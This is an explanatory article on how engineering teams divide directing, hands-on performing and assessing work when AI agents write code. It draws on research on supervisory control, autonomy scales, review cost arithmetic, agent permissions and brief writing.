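# Director, performer and assessor roles for people working with AI agents in engineering teams

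## The three roles and the ideas behind them

Director, performer and assessor are three roles people take on when AI agents write code, run experiments or carry out other engineering tasks. The director decides what an agent should do, sets its limits and steps in while it runs. The performer carries out a task hands-on, with an agent doing part of it. The assessor judges whether the agent's output is right and whether the team may use it. These roles are functions rather than job titles, so one engineer may hold all three in an afternoon, or a team may split them among several people.

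No standards body has defined these three roles, and no known publication uses them in exactly this form, so the labels are only descriptive. Similar divisions of work have been published. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, read the writings of four experienced developers who took up coding agents early, and grouped the human side of the work into three clusters: intent formation (what the system is for and what constraints bind it), design operationalization (preparing what the agent sees and where it works) and evaluation. The first two clusters cover most of what a director does, and there is no separate cluster for hands-on work. A closer match comes from Anthropic's training course *what a strong team looks like*, which asks a team to write a roster stating, for each job, who leads, who drafts or prepares, and how the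 work gets checked, though not who checks it.

Teams have only recently needed names for these roles. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, a 2026 study of what AI has made possible for developers, 12.4% of responses described work that had not existed before: directing AI, deciding when its work is done, and building what it needs. One participant, whose team used AI to write more than 90% of its code, called the team "a manager of agents".

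### Agents, briefs, pull requests and sign-off

An agent takes over more of a task than a tool does. In *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026), a tool, such as a compiler or an autocomplete engine, helps a person carry out a task, whereas an agent accepts an intent, plans a course of action, works through many steps and returns a candidate result for a person to review. Ververs and colleagues define a coding agent as a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) joined to general-purpose software for coding work. Claude Code and OpenAI Codex are examples.

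An agent starts with only its training and the text someone gives it. *Mind the Intent Gap* (2026), which describes a method for building software with agents, calls the context an agent receives for its work a "brief". In the narrower sense that matters for dividing roles, a brief is the written goal, the constraints and the acceptance criteria, which are the conditions the result must meet. A long and detailed brief is a specification.

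Engineering teams keep their code in a shared repository that nobody may change directly. A developer or an agent edits a copy, then submits the edits as a pull request, a proposal that shows which lines would be removed and which would be added. Automated tests run on the proposal. In a code review, someone other than the writer reads it, comments on it, and either approves it or asks for changes. After approval, somebody merges it, and the new code becomes part of the product.

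The unit of sign-off is the smallest piece of work that a person must approve before it counts. It can be one line of code, a pull request of several hundred lines, or an entire backlog (the list of work a team has yet to do). Much of the difference between ways of working with agents is in the size of this unit.

### One small change from start to finish

A hypothetical but ordinary example illustrates the three functions. A company's login page allows unlimited password guesses, so the team wants to add a rate limit, which blocks further attempts after a few failures.

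The director writes the brief. After five failed attempts on one account within fifteen minutes, the login page must refuse more attempts on that account from the same internet address. A correct password resets the count, and all existing tests must still pass. The agent may edit the login code and its tests, but may not add new software libraries or touch the live site. The director asks for a plan before the agent edits anything, and the plan counts failures by address alone. Two hundred employees in an office often share one address, so a few mistyped passwords would lock them all out. The director corrects the plan and lets the agent proceed.

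The performer runs the agent's draft on the team's test system and enters wrong passwords. The log shows every attempt coming from the same address, that of the load balancer, the machine that passes visitors on to the servers. With this draft, any stranger could lock an account's real owner out by guessing wrong five times. The performer knows how the company's network is set up and the agent does not, so the performer writes by hand the few lines that recover the visitor's true address. The performer then has the agent write tests for the fifth attempt, the sixth, and the first one after the fifteen minutes have passed, and runs them.

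The assessor opens the pull request and finds the brief, the changed lines and a list of passed tests. The code stores its count of failed attempts in the memory of whichever server handles the request. The test system has one server, but the live site has three, each with its own count, so an attacker whose attempts reach all three gets fifteen guesses instead of the intended five. The assessor sends the pull request back. The director adds a line to the brief requiring one shared count, the agent changes the code, and the assessor checks it again and approves it.

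Nobody in this story was careless, but the brief did not mention the number of servers. The faulty version met every condition in the brief on the test system, so an assessor who checked it only against the brief would have passed it. An assessor therefore has to judge both whether the output meets the brief and whether the brief specified the right thing.

### Supervisory control and the stages of automation

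The idea of a person who supervises a machine's work, and no longer does the work, comes from the study of aircraft autopilots and industrial robots. Its main framework is Thomas Sheridan's human supervisory control, which Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, summarise in five stages:

1. Plan: the supervisor learns how the process and the machine behave, then settles goals, constraints and a strategy.
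2. Teach: the supervisor turns the plan into instructions that the machine can execute.
3. Monitor: the supervisor watches the machine run and judges whether it is on course.
4. Intervene: the supervisor revises the instructions or takes more direct control.
5. Learn: the supervisor looks back on what happened and uses it in the next plan.

A short loop runs from the Intervene stage back to Teach whenever the instructions need changing, and a long one runs from Intervene through Learn to the next Plan. Most of this model describes a director. The supervisor performs only when taking over the controls, and assessing has no stage of its own because Sheridan included judging results in Monitor. That made sense for an autopilot, because a pilot watching whether the aircraft holds its altitude is also judging the result.

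Code is different because a finished change can look fine and still be wrong. Park and colleagues tested how far the old framework fits by watching 19 experienced developers work with their own agents on their own tasks for about 40 minutes each. They then asked the developers to draw their supervision as a diagram. The resulting framework has seven stages: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets. Teaching at the outset became part of Plan, because a plan in ordinary language is already an instruction the agent can follow. Teach now covers only follow-up prompts after something has gone wrong. In Wait, which is new, developers leave a running agent alone and plan the next task or, as one admitted, watch YouTube. Manual Fix covers corrections that developers make themselves because that is quicker than explaining them. In Update Assets, which replaces Learn, developers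 write lessons into files that the agent will read next time.

Review, the inspection of finished work against what the developer wanted, became a separate stage. One participant explained that it cannot be folded into planning because no plan captures the whole of an intention, so the agent fills the gaps by guessing, and the guesses become visible only in the finished result. The researchers had shown every participant Sheridan's five stages before the drawing began, which could easily have biased the diagrams towards his scheme, so the departure from it is more persuasive. When the same team sorted 1,114 excerpts from developer discussions on Reddit, 366 concerned Review and 73 concerned Monitor. These figures measure discussion rather than hours worked, but they suggest that developers think considerably more about checking finished output than about watching agents run.

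The same field also produced a scale of automation. Sheridan and William Verplank devised its ten levels for the remote operation of undersea machines, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). The levels range from a person doing everything to the computer deciding and acting without regard to the person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens objected in 2000 that one number cannot describe a whole system. They split any task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", on the skills that people lose when machines take over the routine part, belong to the same tradition.

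In the login page example, a team might let the agent do all of the first stage, reading the code and the server logs, and most of the second, finding where the limit belongs. The team may want a person to make the third-stage choice between five attempts and ten, because a lower limit is more secure but annoys more customers. In the fourth stage, the agent may edit files freely, but only a person may merge the changes. Giving the whole task a single level of automation, such as "highly automated", would hide the two points where a person decides.

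Single scales are still popular. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines levels AL0 to AL4 for software work and relates them to ranges on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Anthropic uses a different scale, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 to AL5, so the same labels mean different things in different documents. On Epoch's scale, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported, AI "collaborates" at AL3 by doing large portions of a task under close human direction, and "leads" at AL4 by completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at the "leads" level in August 2026. This figure indicates who did most of the work, but not who checked the result or what they checked it against.

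### Four current schemes

Annie Vella, a software engineer, named the human part "supervisory engineering work" after surveying other engineers for a master's thesis, which she discusses in *The Middle Loop* (2026). Fowler's *Fragments* (2026) quotes her definition of it as the effort of directing AI, evaluating its output and correcting it when it is wrong. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, calls directing, evaluating and correcting the three pillars of supervisory engineering.

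Vella places this work in a "middle loop". Developers already spoke of an inner loop, in which one person writes, tests and debugs code, and an outer loop, in which the team reviews the code, releases it and observes it in use. Agents increasingly run the inner loop, and an engineer supervises them in the middle loop. More than one person seems to have had the idea. The report on a Thoughtworks retreat presented the middle loop as something nobody in the industry had yet named, and Glaser, in *Same Loop, Different Name?*, recognised it from a talk he had given a few weeks earlier.

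Microsoft (2026) describes four patterns of collaboration and ties each to a unit of work. An Author writes the code while AI suggests the next line. An Editor describes a feature in ordinary language, then reviews and edits the agent's full draft. A Director writes a specification, hands off an entire task and evaluates the final product. An Orchestrator runs several agents at once against a shared backlog, sets policy and sees the exceptions they raise. Microsoft identifies a team's pattern by what the person still does, what the agent can do and how much work is signed off at once.

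The scheme of Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, starts from the agent. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they mark five levels by the role left to that user:

- An operator makes the long-term plans and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares planning and execution with the agent and can take over its work at any time.
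- A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads, and may have no means of taking control directly.
- An approver deals only with blockers, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs a signature.
- An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, because a very capable agent can still sit at the lowest level if its makers require it to ask before each step. In their definitions, the "user" may also be another AI agent, which none of the other three schemes provides for.

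In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (2026), Kief Morris, an engineer at Thoughtworks, distinguishes a "why loop", which turns ideas into working software, from a "how loop", which produces the code, tests and other intermediate artefacts. A human in the loop works inside the how loop, often inspecting each line the agent writes. A human on the loop builds and maintains the harness, Morris's word for the specifications, quality checks and workflow guidance that steer the agents. When the output is bad, a person in the loop fixes the artefact or tells the agent to fix it, while a person on the loop changes the harness so that the fault does not come back. In the login case, rewriting the counter would be work in the loop, and adding an automatic test that runs every login change on three servers would be work on the loop.

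| Scheme | What it sorts | The human part | Where judging the result sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vella | An engineer's effort | Direct, evaluate, correct | A named activity, done by the engineer who directs |
| Microsoft | Pieces of work, by unit of sign-off | Author (a line or function), Editor (a complete feature), Director (a task or pull request), Orchestrator (the backlog) | Inside Editor and Director; the Orchestrator sees exceptions |
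| Feng and colleagues | Agents, by how far they involve the user | Operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer | No role for it; the approver signs off on blockers and consequential actions |
| Morris | Positions a person can take towards the process | In the loop (fix the artefact), on the loop (change the harness) | In the loop, a human gate at the code; on the loop, checks inside the harness |

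### Where the schemes disagree

Some of the disagreement is only about words. Microsoft's Director evaluates the final product, so it combines two functions that this trio separates. Morris also has inner, middle and outer loops, but his run inside the how loop and iterate on code, stories (small slices of a feature) and the whole feature, respectively. Vella's middle loop is a layer of supervision, while Morris's is a size of work, although Morris notes that people have described something like his "on the loop" as the middle loop. A team that adopts any of these terms should record whose definition it is using.

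The schemes also differ on whether the human role moves in one direction. Microsoft calls its four patterns "a diagnostic, not a progression", though it introduces them in the same article as a progression that software went through in about four years. Microsoft says that work belongs with a Director or Orchestrator only when it has a clear specification, a measurable definition of good and a feedback loop that does not need a person at every step. Morris thinks people belong on the loop, because agents generate code faster than anyone can inspect it. Feng and colleagues argue that no level is best in itself and that the choice depends on the stakes and on what the user wants to learn or keep control of. Their view and Microsoft's "diagnostic" fit the login example better than a one-way progression does, since the same team could reasonably delegate a change to the page's colours and closely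 supervise a change to its security.

The disagreement with the largest practical consequences is over whether assessing is a separate role. Microsoft treats it as the last step of directing. This makes sense because, as Park's participants also said, the person who wanted the change knows best what they wanted, including anything left out of the brief. Vella treats evaluating and directing as separate activities but leaves both with one engineer. *Agentic Software Engineering*, a 2025 research roadmap, separates them by document. An agent that gets stuck sends a consultation request, and an agent that has finished submits a "merge-readiness pack" of evidence that the work is complete and properly tested. The person who answers may be the one who started the task or a specialist in the subject. Feng's approver comes closest to a separate role, but that person rules on actions as they come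 up and doesn't have to see the finished work. Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep such approvals from becoming "meaningless rubber stamping".

Morris would move most of the judging into the harness, so that people write the checks and agents run them. The assessor still has to decide whether the checks test the right thing. In the login case, every check passed even though the limit was three times too loose.

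The vocabulary of loops helps distinguish two checks that "evaluate" covers. The first happens in the middle loop, when the engineer who directed the agent looks at what came back. The second is the older code review in the outer loop, where a colleague who did not write the brief reads the pull request. Most current schemes describe the first but include little about the second. The engineer's check catches an agent that misread the brief, but only the colleague's review has much chance of catching a brief that was wrong, because a director who forgot about the three servers when writing it will probably forget them again when checking the result.

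That is why assessing should count as a separate function even where one person does everything. A team that treats it as part of directing has no obvious point at which to ask whether a second person should review the work. But separation can make corrections less direct. *Mind the Intent Gap* allows only one person, the "Change Master", to operate the agents that build the product, on the ground that several people operating them would produce diverging briefs and results. Everyone else contributes by writing into a shared statement of intent. An assessor who sent corrections straight to the agent would break that rule, so in the login example the assessor's objection went back through the director.

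## Deciding who does which part of the work

Teams that never decide how to divide work between people and agents still end up with a division, and deadlines tend to shape it. GitLab's *Working with agents*, a guide from a company that makes software-development tools, warns that human review erodes under time pressure wherever the workflow does not require it. GitLab therefore advises teams to choose the points where a person stays involved and to build them into the process. A team can make that choice in four steps:

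1. Split the work into tasks.
2. Rate each task on four points: how clear its goal is, how easily someone can check the result, what a mistake would cost (the stakes), and whether the team could undo it (reversibility).
3. Choose how much of the task the agent does.
4. Name the people who direct the agent, perform the hands-on part and assess the result.

A task is small enough when a single decision about how much of the work the agent does can apply to all of it. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a catalogue of the tasks that make up AI research and development, uses a similar test. It divides any task whose parts AI would plausibly automate at very different times.

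How much of a task an agent can do depends mostly on how clear the task is and how easy the result is to check. An agent with a vague goal fills the gaps by guessing, and GitLab would widen an agent's autonomy only as far as the team can verify its work. The stakes and how easily the result can be reversed mostly determine how much human judgement the task needs. A risky task can therefore still suit an agent if someone can check the result before it takes effect.

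For the third step a team needs words for the agent's share. Microsoft's four patterns would do, but Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5 is finer:

- 0, not used: AI adds nothing.
- 1, marginal: AI is handy now and then for looking something up or polishing text, but the same people do the work in the same way.
- 2, assists: AI noticeably speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person does most of the driving and reviews everything.
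- 3, collaborates: AI does large parts under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together.
- 4, leads: AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.
- 5, autonomous: AI does the whole task, and people have little or no part in it.

Suppose an online shop is moving its card payments to a new provider. The team might divide the job like this:

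| Task | Goal | Checking | If it goes wrong | Agent's share | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the help page on payments | Clear | A minute's reading | Confused customers, until someone corrects the page | 4, leads | One person directs and assesses |
| Connect the checkout to the new provider | Clear, since the provider documents its interface | The provider's test system | Lost sales, until the shop switches back | 4, leads | One engineer directs, a colleague assesses |
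| Decide how to refund orders paid through the old provider | Unclear | No test can settle it | Broken promises to customers | 2, assists | The finance manager performs, an engineer assesses |
| Move customers' saved payment details | Clear | Comparison with the old records | Permanent loss, once the old provider deletes its copy | 3, collaborates | One engineer directs and performs, a colleague assesses before the deletion |

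The help page and the checkout code get the same level, although a fault in the checkout could cost a day's sales. The provider's test system catches most faults before they reach customers, so the higher stakes call for an assessor but don't change the agent's share of the work. A mistake in the refund rules might do less damage, but an agent cannot know what the shop wants to promise its customers, and no test would reveal a wrong guess. Moving the payment details would reach level 4 if only clarity and checking counted, but it stays at level 3 because nobody can reverse the deletion, so an engineer keeps control of each decision.

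GitLab wants one named person to answer for the outcome, however much of the work the agent does, but naming someone does not guarantee that the work happens. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight an organisation achieves, because a company with able reviewers may still skip reviews out of negligence or to save money.

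### How much work agents already lead

Epoch AI created its scale to track how close AI has come to doing AI research by itself. Economists usually study automation with O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US occupations, but its entries are too broad for this purpose. For example, one task it lists for computer research scientists is analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers nearly everything they do.

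Epoch AI's catalogue lists more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The "Run" category covers monitoring training runs, keeping large computing clusters working, and keeping the customer-facing service reliable. Epoch AI's researchers rated the tasks themselves and call the ratings "quite subjective". They also note that the list describes how people do research. AI systems that share information in other ways might never need to write a summary memo, so a low rating on that task would not show that automation was far off.

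Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied the scale to its own research in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented the resulting R&D Automation Index, along with figures on the oversight of agents and the use of computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them under 542 headings, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then researched how the company did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned each kind a level on the scale.

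By this measure, the share of the work that Claude led rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Mint reported that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and that none had reached level 5. Part of the jump may come from how the index counts. If much of the work was already near the top of level 3 in February, a modest gain in reliability could have moved a quarter of the work into level 4.

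The ratings also come from the company's own models. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Written records can also miss human work. If an engineer spends twenty minutes repairing an agent's output and leaves no trace of it in Slack, a model reading the records would overstate the agent's share.

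At the "leads" level, people still choose the task, write the request, correct the agent as it works and approve the result. They therefore do most of the directing and assessing, but perform only the parts the agent cannot finish. The definition sets no standard for approval, so a task stays at level 4 whether the engineer reads every line or only glances at the result.

### When a human assessment pays

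Reading every line takes time that the reviewer could spend on something else. Expected-value arithmetic gives a rough test of whether a review is worth that time. Let p be the chance that a defect remains after the automated checks, d the chance that a reviewer catches it, L the loss if it gets through, and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the team loses p × L on average. With one, it pays c and still loses p × (1 − d) × L, because reviewers miss some defects. The review is the cheaper choice when

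p × d × L > c

Suppose that p is 5%, d is 0.6 and a review costs $40. If a defect would cost $2,000, the review is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $60, so the team should review the change. If a defect would cost $500, the review is worth $15, so the team should skip it. The review breaks even when a defect would cost about $1,333. GitLab gives similar advice, recommending checkpoints where the stakes justify them and lighter oversight where the risk is low.

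Few teams know p or d, but the rule uses only their product, the share of reviews that find a real defect. If reviewers read 1,000 changes and find defects in 30, the product is 3%, as in the example. To estimate p and d separately, the team also has to check later for defects the reviewers missed. If it finds them in another 20 of those changes, then 50 of the 1,000 had defects and the reviewers caught 60% of them. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies run retrospectives on how well their oversight works, though they rate these the most laborious of the oversight metrics they propose. Tracking how researchers spend their time, which would help to estimate c, takes less effort.

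The cost c should include the value of whatever the reviewer would otherwise have done. Where reviewers are scarce, that can far exceed an hour's wages. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint on Anthropic's output by June 2026.

Rare catastrophes are harder to fit into the rule, because L is an average and one disaster can make up most of it. Suppose 999 defects in 1,000 cost $500 each, and the other destroys customer data and costs $5 million. The average loss is then about $5,500, and a review is worth about $165. A team that estimated L from the defects it remembered would probably get $500 and skip the review. But reviewers may be worse at spotting an unusual fault. If they would catch the disastrous one only one time in ten, the review is worth about $40, which is no more than it costs. Backups,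 or barring the agent from deleting data, would then protect customers better than more review. The average also doesn't reflect whether the company would survive the loss, and a team facing ruin may reasonably pay for reviews that fail the test.

Uncertainty about p also matters, because early reviews help the team estimate p as well as catch defects. If p is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, its average is still 5% and the $2,000 change still deserves a review, but that review is actually worth either $12 or $108. After a hundred reviews the team would have a good idea which, since reviewers would have found about five defects if p is 9% and probably one or none if it is 1%. It is also sensible to review a sample of the cheap changes that fail the test, because p may rise when the team adopts a new model or gives the agent a new kind of task, and without samples nobody would notice.

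The rule also leaves out what colleagues learn from reading each other's code, and it is irrelevant where a regulator requires a review anyway.

### One person in all three roles

*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank, in August and September 2025. A single engineer built a digital signature service for people without an account at the bank, a job planned for a team of four. The engineer had more than eight years' experience, four of them with the bank's own systems.

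Four agents supported the engineer. A product manager agent turned business needs into features, and a specification agent read the project's nine code repositories and drafted a detailed specification for each feature. A third agent wrote the core of the service, including the business rules and what customers see, and the engineer checked each piece against the specification. The fourth worked unsupervised on the infrastructure and the connections to other systems. Automated checks blocked any code that failed a security scan, an accessibility check or a 90% target for test coverage, and a person made the final checks before each release.

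The division between core and non-core work is a simple version of the rating step, since tasks that needed more judgement got more human oversight. The engineer could not always tell in advance which tasks were core, but learned this during the first three weeks by seeing where the agents' output kept needing correction.

The project delivered five features in nine weeks instead of the planned eighteen. Staffing cost R$60,000, compared with an original project cost of R$492,000, and the AI tools added an estimated R$5,000 to R$7,000. The engineer accepted 90% of the AI-generated code at the first review without structural changes. One defect appeared after validation and none after release.

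The study covered one project, and the engineer was also one of the researchers. The 90% figure is largely the director's judgment of work the director had assigned. All 113 integration tests passed, but the bank required them to pass before any feature could ship, so the pass rate is weak evidence of quality. The bank's managers used the same figures in their regular reporting, though no outsider audited them.

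The engineer held almost every role, but an accessibility specialist signed off each feature by hand, and the one late defect was an accessibility bug. Work still took 15 to 20 days to pass through the bank's process even as output rose, which Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute to release windows, accessibility sign-offs and handoffs to other teams. The agents had removed most of the waiting between specialists within the project, where questions that used to take days now took minutes, but work still had to wait for people outside it.

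The arrangement relied heavily on what the engineer already knew. When an older system had undocumented behavior, the specification omitted it, the agents' code broke it, and the rework took more effort than a fuller specification would have. If the engineer had left, nobody else would have understood the whole project. Vilas Boas and colleagues would prefer a pair of engineers who review each other's work directing the agents, with a product strategist shared among several pairs, but they have not tested this. They would also keep larger teams for unfamiliar subjects, for products whose goals are still in dispute, and for systems whose failure would cause widespread damage.

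### A small team with split roles

CAIA (Collaborative Agentic Intent Alignment), the method that *Mind the Intent Gap* describes, assigns the work to several people from the start. A Project Master owns the project and appoints a Change Master for each change. The Change Master forms a small group of Leads, each of whom brings one discipline, such as architecture, user experience or quality. A change then passes through seven steps:

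1. Describe: the Project Master writes down what the change is for and what it covers.
2. Analyse: some of the Leads explore the change, each from their own discipline.
3. Review: Leads who took no part in the analysis approve or reject it in writing. They do so before the group meets, so that nobody's opinion anchors the others.
4. Align: the group settles the open questions, and the Change Master decides whether to go ahead.
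5. Build: the Change Master runs the agent. Nobody may now alter the statement of intent or the membership of the group.
6. Validate: the group checks the product against the statement of intent. Small faults send the change back to Build, and a new understanding of the problem sends it back to the earlier steps.
7. Update Knowledge: an agent proposes what the team should record for next time, and the Change Master reviews the proposal.

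The Project Master and the Change Master direct, and the Leads do much of the assessing. CAIA has no separate performer. When the team has deliberately left part of the solution open, the Leads discuss each choice as the agent proposes it, but the Change Master still operates the agent.

Much of the assessing in CAIA happens before any code exists, when mistakes take the least work to correct. In the login example, a Lead who looked after the company's servers could have mentioned at the Review step that there were three. But the Change Master can proceed despite a Lead's rejection, and the ban on reviewing one's own work covers only the analysis. In the Validate step, the people who agreed on the intent check the product against that same intent, so a mistake they all share could go unnoticed both times.

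Evidence that CAIA works is thin so far. Ni2, a company of about 50 people that makes software for managing digital infrastructure, has used it since early 2026. About ten employees have worked with it on 19 changes across four projects, and some of the changes are unfinished. Most of the team members describe the approach positively. The researchers are preparing a controlled comparison in which some groups of students will follow CAIA and others will work as they like.

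### A separate assessing group

Where a wrong judgement could do enormous damage, the review-value rule can justify a separate group that spends months on a single assessment. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, did this kind of work at Anthropic in 2026, assessing claims about the whole company rather than individual pull requests. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's own conclusions about the danger.

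For the review, Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's central estimate that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. This estimate does not confirm the 26% in Anthropic's index, because the index measures who does the work, not how fast results come.

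An outside group depends on the organisation it assesses for access. Anthropic, for example, had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR published. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers know that important evidence is missing, but they cannot check METR's reasoning against it.

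Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor measures such as the automation index and so could check the levels that Claude assigned.

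## Directing agents through briefs, limits and interventions

The director's part of a task begins before the agent starts and continues after it stops. It has eight steps:

1. State the outcome and why it matters.
2. Cut the work into pieces that an agent can handle.
3. Write the acceptance criteria.
4. Set the agent's permissions.
5. Approve its plan.
6. Watch its progress.
7. Step in when something goes wrong.
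8. Record what the team learned.

The first three steps may take only a few lines of text on a small task, while the director may repeat steps 5 to 7 many times on a large one.

### Writing the brief

Suppose the online shop has moved to its new payment provider, and some customers now get two confirmation emails for one order. A director in a hurry might write this brief:

> Some customers get two confirmation emails for one order. Fix this and make sure all the tests pass.

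An agent could meet it by sending each customer at most one email an hour. The duplicates would stop and the existing tests would probably pass, but someone who placed two orders before lunch would get only one confirmation. A better brief for the same task takes a few minutes longer to write:

> - Outcome: every paid order produces one confirmation email. Customers who get two think the shop has charged them twice, and about thirty a week call support.
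> - Context: the payment provider repeats its notice of a payment if the shop's server takes more than ten seconds to reply. The shop sends an email for every notice.
> - Done when: (a) a repeated notice produces no second email, even if both copies arrive at the same time; (b) two orders from one customer produce two emails; (c) if the email service is down, the customer gets the email once the service recovers.
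> - Limits: change only the code that handles payment notices, and add tests for it. Don't change the existing tests. Don't send anything to real addresses.
> - Ask before changing the database, or if any of these conditions conflict.
> - Evidence: show the test for (a) failing on the old code and passing on the new.

Condition (b) rules out the hourly limit. Without (c), code that gave up after one failed attempt would also pass. The last line is there because a test that passes on both the old and new code doesn't show whether the fix works. The reason for the task helps the agent make choices the brief doesn't cover. For example, an agent that notices duplicate text-message receipts can infer that they would cause the same worry about double charging, and report them.

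The director writes the criteria before the agent starts because a working result is persuasive. Someone who sees the finished code first will probably check that the duplicates have stopped and may never think of the customer with two orders.

The email fix is small enough for one agent. Making the server reply to the provider faster would be a separate task because it involves different code and a different measure of success. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) reprints a real prompt that divides a task further. A developer wanted users to be able to score annotations from 1 to 4. He described what a user would do and see, left one panel of the screen for later, and listed the three steps of adding a field to the data, making the number keys work, and drawing the scores. He then told the agent to do only the first step.

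### Setting limits and steering the work

Permissions control what an agent can do, regardless of its brief. They cover which files it may change, which commands it may run without asking, whether it can reach the internet and which passwords it holds. For the email task, the agent needs a copy of the code and a test mailbox. Without the password for the live email service, it cannot use that service to write to real customers, even if it misreads the brief.

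Having a person approve every action becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Cursor, whose code editor includes agents, combines three safeguards instead. An allowlist names the commands that may always run, a sandbox contains the effects of others by running them in a sealed-off environment, and a classifier automatically reviews actions that need a judgement about context. Cursor reports that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and returns an explanation so that the agent can look for a safer way. Users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats in this mode. These are the vendor's own figures, and they measure how rarely the system interrupts people, not how many harmful actions it lets through.

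Human approval is probably most useful for irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls, single actions such as running a command or sending a message, from customers who build on its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls from limited context, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that a team could require approval for every irreversible action without much delay.

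The agent then proposes a plan, which the director reads mainly for wrong assumptions. A mistaken hourly limit on emails, for example, would be one line in a plan but much harder to notice in the finished code. Of the 11 developers whom Huang and colleagues watched building new features, eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft by the agent, and one had the agent polish a human-written plan. Some teams save plans alongside the code. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) classified 85 such files from open-source projects and found that 23 supported maintenance and 18 supported writing new code, so planning isn't only for new features.

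While the agent runs, the director looks for signs of trouble. *Agentic Software Engineering* lists four: test results that differ between attempts, spending that outpaces the budget, repeated requests for help with the same task, and output that drifts from the brief. But it also notes that no signal is reliable, because a stuck agent and an exploring one can look the same from outside. Setting some stopping points in advance, such as three failed attempts at the same test, is therefore safer.

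A director can step in by supplying a missing fact, redirecting the agent, editing the code by hand, or stopping the run and starting again. Supplying a missing fact usually takes only a short message. If the brief was wrong, starting again may be better because the agent's earlier work is based on the mistake.

The final step is to record anything that would help with later tasks in a file that agents read before they start. After the email fix, the shop might record that the payment provider repeats its notices, so any code that handles them must tolerate repeats. These files should stay short. According to *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026), they can reduce an agent's running time and output, but unnecessary requirements in them have lowered task success and increased the number of tokens (units of text) that the model processes.

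### Files for each step

*Agentic Software Engineering* proposes documents for most of the work of directing agents. Each is kept under version control, so the team can see who changed what and when.

| Document | Who writes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| BriefingScript | Director | The goal and its value, success criteria, context and known pitfalls, a suggested approach with constraints, and the tests for acceptance |
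| LoopScript | Director | How agents divide the work, how strict the process is, budgets, review points and the evidence required |
| MentorScript | Director, with the team | Lasting rules, such as a requirement to test every new function |
| Consultation Request Pack | Agent | A decision the agent cannot make alone, with options and a recommendation |
| Merge-Readiness Pack | Agent | Evidence of completeness, testing and code quality, the reasons for the approach, and a record for auditors |
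| Version Controlled Resolution | Director or a specialist | The answer to a consultation request or a merge-readiness pack |

The LoopScript exists because an agent cannot tell how much is at stake, so it may overthink a trivial request or do too little on a critical one. The director can use the LoopScript to grant full autonomy for a simple bug or demand several reviews for a security patch. It also lets the director have several agents attempt the same brief, then choose the best result or combine parts of different ones.

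Explicit rules determine when an agent must ask for help. It sends a consultation request when a rule requires one (for instance, before a security-sensitive change), when it cannot resolve a trade-off from the available context, when repeated failures suggest that more attempts won't work, or when it has used up its budget.

In the published example, an online service limits each customer to 100 requests a minute. The brief requires the agent to keep the count in Redis, a fast shared data store, and notes that copies of the data lag by about 50 milliseconds. The agent finds that this lag could let a burst of requests through on the payments service. It presents two solutions, estimated at two and four hours of work, and recommends one. A person chooses the four-hour solution and accepts the remaining risk, and the merge-readiness pack cites that decision.

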